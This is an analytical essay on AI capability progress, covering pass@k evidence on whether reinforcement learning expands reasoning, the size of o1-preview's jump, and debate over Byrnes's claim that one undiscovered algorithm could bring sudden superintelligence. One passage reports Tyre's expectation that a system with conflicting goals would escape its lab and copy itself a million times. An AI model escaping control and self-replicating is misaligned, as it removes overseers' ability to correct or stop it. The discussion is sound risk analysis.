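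pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose an untrained model solves each of two problems 2 per cent of the time, and training raises its success rate to 60 per cent on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. The average score on a single attempt rises from 2 to 30 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the untrained model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

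Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that involve pictures. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the untrained ones overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave much the same result. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions increased the range of problems it could solve.

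A model without reasoning training might get some answers right by luck. To check, Yue and colleagues took the hardest problems such a model had solved in a set of school mathematics questions and read the reasoning behind its correct answers. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. Luck would also have helped little in programming, where an answer has to pass every test.

Other evidence also suggests that training draws on abilities the model already had. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the untrained model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that starting an untrained model's answer with a word such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain, even though the word cannot have taught the model mathematics.

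The replies to Yue and colleagues concern both how to count successes and which problems to use. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was correct and an automated check approved the reasoning. On that measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters outperformed its untrained version at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The automated check covers many more solutions than Yue and colleagues could read by hand, but the result depends on the check being reliable.

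Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that the effect of training varied with the size of the model and the task. On AIME problems, their untrained 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts, but the untrained 32-billion-parameter model never caught up. On logic-grid puzzles, training enabled models of both sizes to solve more problems. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model trained in stages learned to solve all of a family of artificial problems meant to require unfamiliar strategies.

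The 2026 experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues also gave mixed results. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem, Qwen solved 90 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems before training on mathematics and 83 per cent afterwards, but its share of the 2025 problems rose from 77 to 83 per cent. Each year's test has only 30 problems, so each change amounts to two problems. The gain was much clearer on a planning task that the untrained model rarely solved, where the share of problems solved rose from 34 to 51 per cent. In 12.7 per cent of its responses, the trained model also used an approach that appeared in none of 16 answers from the untrained model to the same question, though a larger sample might have included some of those approaches.

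In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), independent researcher Shan Yang compared 20 trained models with the models they started from. Yang divided each gain into three parts: finishing more answers before the length limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. But all 20 starting models already wrote long reasoning, so we can't infer from these results how much a model gains when it first learns to do so.

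Whether training creates an ability or brings out an existing one depends partly on the definition. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts training as expanding ability only if the trained model can solve some problem that the original could not solve in any number of attempts. On a strict reading, a language model could already write nearly every proof, because it gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. By the same standard, a program that makes random moves can already play brilliant Go. If training raises a success rate from one in a million to one in two, calling the ability old is technically defensible but not very useful.

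The gain from reasoning training seems to depend partly on what the model learned before. In mathematics, reasoning training looks a lot like a missing gear, a fairly simple addition that makes skills from pre-training far more useful. Such an addition should do almost nothing for a model that lacks the other skills, and training in other subjects did indeed do little for logic. But training on logic problems raised the score of Yang, Wang and colleagues' small model from 21 to 98 per cent. Reinforcement learning is therefore also a general algorithm in the way that AlphaZero is, but someone has to supply the problems and a way of checking the answers in each field.

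### How large was the jump?

Epoch AI's index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, gives a rough idea of how much o1-preview changed overall progress. In Epoch AI's table, the record rose from 125.8 on 14 March 2023 to 130.0 on 20 June 2024. That is 4.2 points in 1.27 years, or about 3.3 points a year. When o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024, the record rose to 135.9. At the old rate, those 5.9 points would have taken 1.8 years, and only 0.2 years had passed:

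5.9 / 3.3 − 0.2 ≈ 1.6 years

The discontinuity is therefore about 1.6 years of progress. This is much less than the 10 years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity, and less than half the size of the jump in computer chess in 2008. It is still a large gain for 12 weeks. The index covers many subjects, so a gain in one narrow field could hardly have produced it.

The estimate depends heavily on the old rate, which comes from only 15 months of records. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in AI progress to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. If the underlying rate had already doubled to 6.6 points a year by that summer, the same jump would equal only about eight months of progress. If Epoch's date is right, reasoning training can't have started the faster progress, though it may have kept it going. But the date is fitted to a small number of record scores and could easily be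 wrong by a few months.

The index also doesn't separate the effect of better training from the effect of using more compute per answer. Earlier models usually wrote little or no reasoning before answering, while o1-preview could write thousands of tokens. A fairer comparison would let the older models use as much compute on each question as o1-preview did.

Yue and colleagues' experiments come close to this by giving models without reasoning training many attempts, and those models often catch up with the trained ones. But a model gets credit if any attempt is right, and someone using it to solve a new problem may have no way to tell which attempt that is. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time on its first try is much more useful than one that gets one of 256 attempts right, even if both have the same knowledge.

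## Whether an undiscovered algorithm could do more

The Transformer and reasoning training each improved many abilities, but the gains were uneven and took years to build up. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks this is because researchers have not yet found the most important algorithm. In *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that a small group could discover it and soon afterwards build a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything. He estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance instead expect language models to improve smoothly until they reach superintelligence.

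### Byrnes's argument

1. The cortex is more or less one learning algorithm. It consists of about 100 million similar units, which start out in a random state and learn from experience.
2. The design of the whole brain fits in a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also has to describe the rest of the body. It changed little after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.
3. That one design, without modification, invented farming, science, computers and rockets.
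4. Language models lack this algorithm. They can't write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, and Byrnes doubts that more training will ever enable them to.
5. A much better learning algorithm therefore exists, and sooner or later someone will find it.

The new AI could learn any subject by itself, though it would not know them all from the start. Byrnes compares it to a person who picks up the controls of an unfamiliar robot and improves within hours, without anyone redesigning their brain. He expects that developers who want a language model to run a restaurant will collect files from restaurant owners or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. An AI with the missing algorithm would work out how to run one without this help. Even if it had never come across cryptocurrency, it might understand the subject better than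 any human expert after a day of study. A single algorithm would thus lead to an extremely broad range of abilities, which the AI would gain as fast as it could study.

Byrnes guesses that once the new method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take at most 30 person-years of research and two years of calendar time. He also guesses that a single gaming chip could train a system with human-level ability, using a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4. He expects the discovery in 5 to 25 years.

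The third step is good evidence that one learning algorithm can support broad abilities. But humans had essentially the same brain for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, so the algorithm was not enough without accumulated knowledge. Byrnes can reply that an AI would start with access to that knowledge in written form. His estimate for the gaming chip is harder to defend. One reader pointed out that the brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing even one byte for each would take thousands of times more memory than such a chip has. If Byrnes is right anyway, many people have owned suitable hardware for years without finding the algorithm, which suggests that it is hard to find.

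### Is the cortex the missing part?

Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and none has led to a simulation with much practical use. Byrnes concludes that the cortex's algorithm is still unknown. But language models may already use something like it. One reader, who had modelled the basal ganglia (structures beneath the cortex that help to select actions), thought that the cortex and the Transformer do roughly the same job of building a large predictive model of the world. If so, language models may mainly lack a counterpart to the brain areas outside the cortex, and a general AI might be a language model with a few additions.

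Another reader cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who believes that machine learning has already discovered much of how the cortex works. The same reader noted that several newer architectures match the Transformer but do not greatly outperform it, and inferred that they share a bottleneck and that most progress comes from scale. Someone else replied that the bottleneck might be a property of the whole approach, in which case a very different algorithm could avoid it. The similarity between architectures fits both explanations.

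The size of the genome is weaker evidence than it seems. Its three billion letters, with four possibilities for each, amount to about 750 megabytes. That limits how long the brain's instructions can be, but not how many separate ideas they contain or how hard those ideas are to find. A password of 20 random letters is short, but there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible ones. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who wrote a long reply to Byrnes, thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet researchers took many years to work it out.

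Even if evolution did depend on one crucial idea, AI researchers may already have found its equivalent. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a 2021 discussion, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy asked why Yudkowsky thought the decisive innovation was still to come. It might have been neural networks, or backpropagation, the method of working out how each weight contributed to an error.

### Would cruder versions come first?

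A learning algorithm, unlike a password, may work fairly well when it is only nearly right. Christiano and Shulman have long argued that this spreads out the gains from a new idea, and Greenblatt applied the argument to Byrnes's case.

1. Before anyone has the complete algorithm, someone will have a worse version of it.
2. Developers will combine that version with language models wherever this helps, so its first gains will add to existing progress.
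3. An inefficient version can still be worth running on an enormous computer. More than a year before a gaming chip can train a superintelligence, someone will probably use a large cluster to train a system that does much of the work of AI research.
4. These early results will attract money and researchers, who will improve the algorithm step by step.

Byrnes accepts that worse versions of the new method will come first, but he thinks hardly anyone will notice them, because language models will already be able to do everything those versions can. He expects the method to be almost finished by the time it can do something that language models can't. He compares this to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled player but very little more to become far better than any human.

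Greenblatt replied that computers took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. He also estimated how much extra compute AlphaZero's algorithm would need to go from a skilled human, two standard deviations above the median player, to 7.5 above it, which is well beyond the best human. If each tenfold increase in compute gains r standard deviations, then

extra compute needed = 10^(5.5 / r)

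Greenblatt puts r between 2 and 4 for Go, which means that covering the gap would take between about 24 and 560 times as much compute (he rounds this to between 30 and 300). For future AI near the level of top human experts, he expects r to be only about 1.2, and the same gap would then take nearly 40,000 times as much. Standard deviations in Go may not be comparable with those in science, but the calculation shows that "very little more" could still mean years of building computers.

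Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about whether to train an incomplete brain-like algorithm to imitate human text. Greenblatt thinks developers could get useful results early this way, but Byrnes thinks it would do more harm than good. He argues that people notice when something they hear baffles them, whereas a language model learns to repeat it. He adds that children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children did in Nicaragua, and that a language model trained on no language never would. A reader pointed to a 2017 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel in which artificial agents that had seen no human language developed signals with interpretable meanings. This weakens Byrnes's example somewhat, though those agents were much simpler than language models.

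One reader pointed out that evolution seems to support Greenblatt, since natural selection could only build the brain from improvements that were each useful when they arose. The reader conceded that one improvement might still have supplied most of the value. Engineers also don't have to follow evolution's order. People developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines, but a copy of a modern one, built piece by piece, may do nothing until the last piece is in. The same could be true if researchers copy the brain's parts without understanding what each one does.

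### The "additional miracle"

Shulman expects AI to speed up its own development as it approaches human ability, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. He also objected that it would be a "separate, additional miracle" if, just as this was starting, someone found a secret algorithm that brought an unprecedented jump without any worse predecessors.

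Bensinger answered that there would be no coincidence, because the algorithm would cause the explosion. An AI that can reason about the physical world in general can do AI research, just as humans can. He thinks the two events seem separate only to someone who accepts the idea of an intelligence explosion but doubts that general intelligence is a distinct thing to invent.

This explains the timing well, but not why the algorithm should have no worse predecessors. Bensinger thought that even a scaled-up GPT-3 would make sudden leaps once it could reason about messy physical environments at all. Another participant suggested that GPT-3, MuZero and Tesla's Autopilot already reasoned this way, but badly. Bensinger excluded MuZero and Autopilot. He could see a case for GPT-3 but did not think it was really doing this kind of reasoning. If poor reasoning counts as a weaker form of the same ability,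 the algorithm already has worse predecessors.

### Simple inventions that came late

If a simple and immensely valuable idea were available, we might expect someone to have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that technology usually works this way, but lists four possible exceptions.

| Invention | Could it have come much earlier? | What did it improve? |
|---|---|---|
| "Torpedo" baseball bat (2025), with more of its weight where the player tends to hit the ball | Probably | Batting, slightly |
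| Wheels on suitcases | Probably | Carrying luggage |
| Bitcoin | Perhaps by some years | Digital payments and saving, with a value that took years to grow |
| Nuclear chain reaction | Hardly, because physicists discovered fission only in 1938 | Weapons and power generation, enormously |

The first two examples show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but their gains were small and narrow. The chain reaction was important enough, but it followed within a few years of the physics that made it possible. Byrnes answers that AI may likewise be waiting for a piece of theory. That could be true, but then the chain reaction is an example of an advance that needed new science first, rather than a simple trick that everyone overlooked.

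Byrnes's examples from mathematics are more useful. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, remains unproven despite a $1 million prize and the promise of lasting fame, so a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick discovery. Researchers were also confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until Judea Pearl and others developed a simple framework. Of all his examples, this framework comes closest to a single late idea with broad uses, since it applies in both medicine and economics, but it did not suddenly transform either field.

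### How often do technologies jump?

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps of at least ten years' progress in other technologies. When it assessed the arguments about AGI, it had verified around five and knew of several other likely ones, but had not finished the investigation. It concluded that large jumps are rare and judged the one-algorithm argument weak. People have invented many simple things before, and if even those seldom caused large jumps, the simplicity of intelligence would not make one likely. AI Impacts would find the argument compelling if there were strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and if very simple inventions turned out to tend to cause jumps that its search had missed.

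The count of five is hard to turn into a rate without knowing how many technologies AI Impacts examined. A reader of the 2021 discussions instead went through the histories of 50 technologies and judged whether each contained a discontinuity. He thought 12 (24 per cent), including aviation, radar and aluminium, plausibly had a big one. These were impressions rather than measurements, and some did not hold up. For example, he counted the transistor as a possible case because a new type was invented in 1959, but another reader cited data showing that the growth of computing power per dollar hardly changed at that time.

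The two results conflict less than they seem to, because 24 per cent is the chance of a big jump at some point in a technology's history. If the jump were equally likely to fall in any of ten stages of development, the chance of a big jump in one particular stage, such as the arrival of AGI, would be 2.4 per cent.

Bensinger doubts that such rates are relevant. Someone who learned in 1800 that future physicists would build a bomb able to destroy a city could not have estimated its power from the history of steam engines and telescopes. He thinks AGI is similar, because human intelligence has already changed the world once. Rohin Shah replied that nuclear bombs depended on entirely new physics and that he saw nothing equivalent in AI, so he would start with a probability of about 5 per cent for this kind of jump and change it only for a specific reason. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open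 Philanthropy, worried that anyone who thinks the jump is more likely than that would have to be as confident in countless start-ups that promise to revolutionise their industries. Ngo took a middle position, arguing that we can learn from the history of technology how often people make great leaps of insight, even though we can't learn how minds work from the history of bridges.

Ngo's point seems right, and it doesn't rule out evidence from AI itself. Shulman said that huge kinks in the graphs of progress on automated programming or university competition mathematics would persuade him that Yudkowsky was right, if they came from a local discovery much bigger than the Transformer rather than from more computing power. Reasoning training is the nearest candidate so far, but its jump of about 1.6 years on Epoch AI's index is far short of the ten-year gains he had in mind.

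### If only one part is missing

Yudkowsky guessed in a TED talk that superintelligence was zero to two Transformer-sized breakthroughs away. Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, argued in response that the difference between zero and one is enormous. If no breakthrough is missing, models will improve step by step from intern level to that of a leading researcher, perhaps quickly. If one is missing, the first system to include it will also have everything that language models already do better than people, including far broader knowledge, great speed and, in effect, a larger working memory. Tyre calls this a capability overhang.

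Byrnes expects the missing part to be a deep insight, but Tyre's argument works equally well if it is a simple component. Tyre suggests that even clever software around a model might be enough.

In the weakest-component model, suppose that research in chemistry, law and engineering depends on knowledge and speed, which are both at 0.95, memory, at 0.9, and the ability to learn from one's own work, at 0.1. Success in all three fields is then 0.1, the level of the weakest component. If the first version of a new method raises that component to 0.9, success jumps to 0.9 in all three. If the first version raises it only to 0.2 and the next to 0.3, success rises to 0.2 and then 0.3, so the three abilities still improve together, but gradually. The overhang is therefore a good reason to expect a broad gain, but the gain will be sudden only if the first version works well.

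One reply to Tyre gave reasons to doubt that it would. OpenAI had a prototype of its reasoning models by November 2023, ten months before it released o1-preview, and the respondent considered the resulting progress very continuous. He gave roughly a 10 per cent chance that a breakthrough within a single month will lead from much weaker AI to very powerful AI, and about 40 per cent to the less dramatic possibility that very powerful AI will arrive while methods less than a year old are making progress substantially faster. Tyre accepts that the first version may be poor, but he expects developers to scale up anything that does what earlier models could not.

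If such a system had goals that conflicted with people's, Tyre expects it would escape from the lab that developed it and copy itself a million times. AI Impacts considered whether easy copying could itself cause a jump, and points out that all software is easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but on each one it replaces a slightly worse audio player. Copying therefore enlarges an existing jump rather than creating one.

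Tyre's argument is also hard to combine with Byrnes's. A new part can put a language model's knowledge to use only if developers can attach it to the model. Byrnes expects the new algorithm to start from a random state, so it would have to learn everything from scratch. He does expect a different overhang, of about 100,000 neuroscience papers that researchers could use to fill in the details once they understood the basic principle.

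### What might be missing

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asks how different a new method would have to be. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he notes that the AI researcher Yann LeCun wants to replace language models but keep deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. Alexander estimates the waiting time with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something is likely to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the last advance of a given size came a years ago, the rule gives

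chance of another within t years = t / (t + a)

The Transformer came nine years before he wrote, so the formula gives a 25 per cent chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50 per cent chance within nine. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it gives a 25 per cent chance within about five years and a 50 per cent chance within 16. The formula assumes that another such advance exists and that researchers are no closer to it than the dates imply, so it gives only a rough starting point.

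Alexander also doubts that a new method would cause a jump in capabilities. He thinks developers will look for a new method only when language models stop improving with scale, and that progress will then continue from the same level at the same rate. But he says developers could immediately give the new method enormous amounts of compute. If its advantage grew with scale, as the Transformer's did, it might start far above the old trend.

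Continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new experience after training, was the most discussed missing component in 2025 and 2026. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, explains the problem by comparing AI with the brain. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly without overwriting old ones, while the neocortex changes slowly, much as an artificial network does in training. Language models have nothing like the hippocampus. Many researchers consider this a big obstacle to general-purpose AI, perhaps the biggest. If they are right, the missing part is not in the neocortex, where Byrnes expects to find the main secret.

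A model with good enough notes might never have to change its weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes systems that keep notes and retrieve them later, and models that can take in more than a million tokens at once. But a model can only take in so much at once, and it may not find the right note when it needs it. Byrnes doubts that notes can replace learning. He argues that language models left alone for the equivalent of a century could not develop entirely new sciences, because they would never build the new concepts into their weights.

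None of these writers cites an experiment that measures how many unrelated tasks continual learning would improve. The closest evidence is GPT-6 Astra's improvement on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles when a harness managed its working text. That result supports the use of notes, but it comes from only one kind of test. A proper experiment would add continual learning to a model, keep everything else the same and test it in many fields. We should expect little gain on short exam questions and a much larger one on jobs that last for weeks, whatever the subject.

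### How Byrnes's claims have fared

Byrnes expected to find out fairly soon whether he was right about language models. His main example still holds, since nobody has reported an AI that founded a company and reached $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. But this is a very demanding test because, as one reader remarked, most people also have a manager who assigns their tasks and keeps the larger project on track.

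He also predicted that language models would remain research tools, like search engines and programming software, and would not become autonomous researchers. This prediction looks less secure. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic stated that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. But people supervised the work, and the figures came from ratings made by Anthropic's own models. An outside test gave a less favourable result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results.

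Byrnes's claim that existing human knowledge sets a natural ceiling for language models has held up worst, at least in mathematics. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warns that the others may contain errors. If even a modest share are correct and new, a model can go well beyond the text it learned from, unless this one relies on an algorithm that OpenAI hasn't described. Byrnes could still be right about fields such as business, where answers are harder to check and it may take years to learn whether a decision was good.
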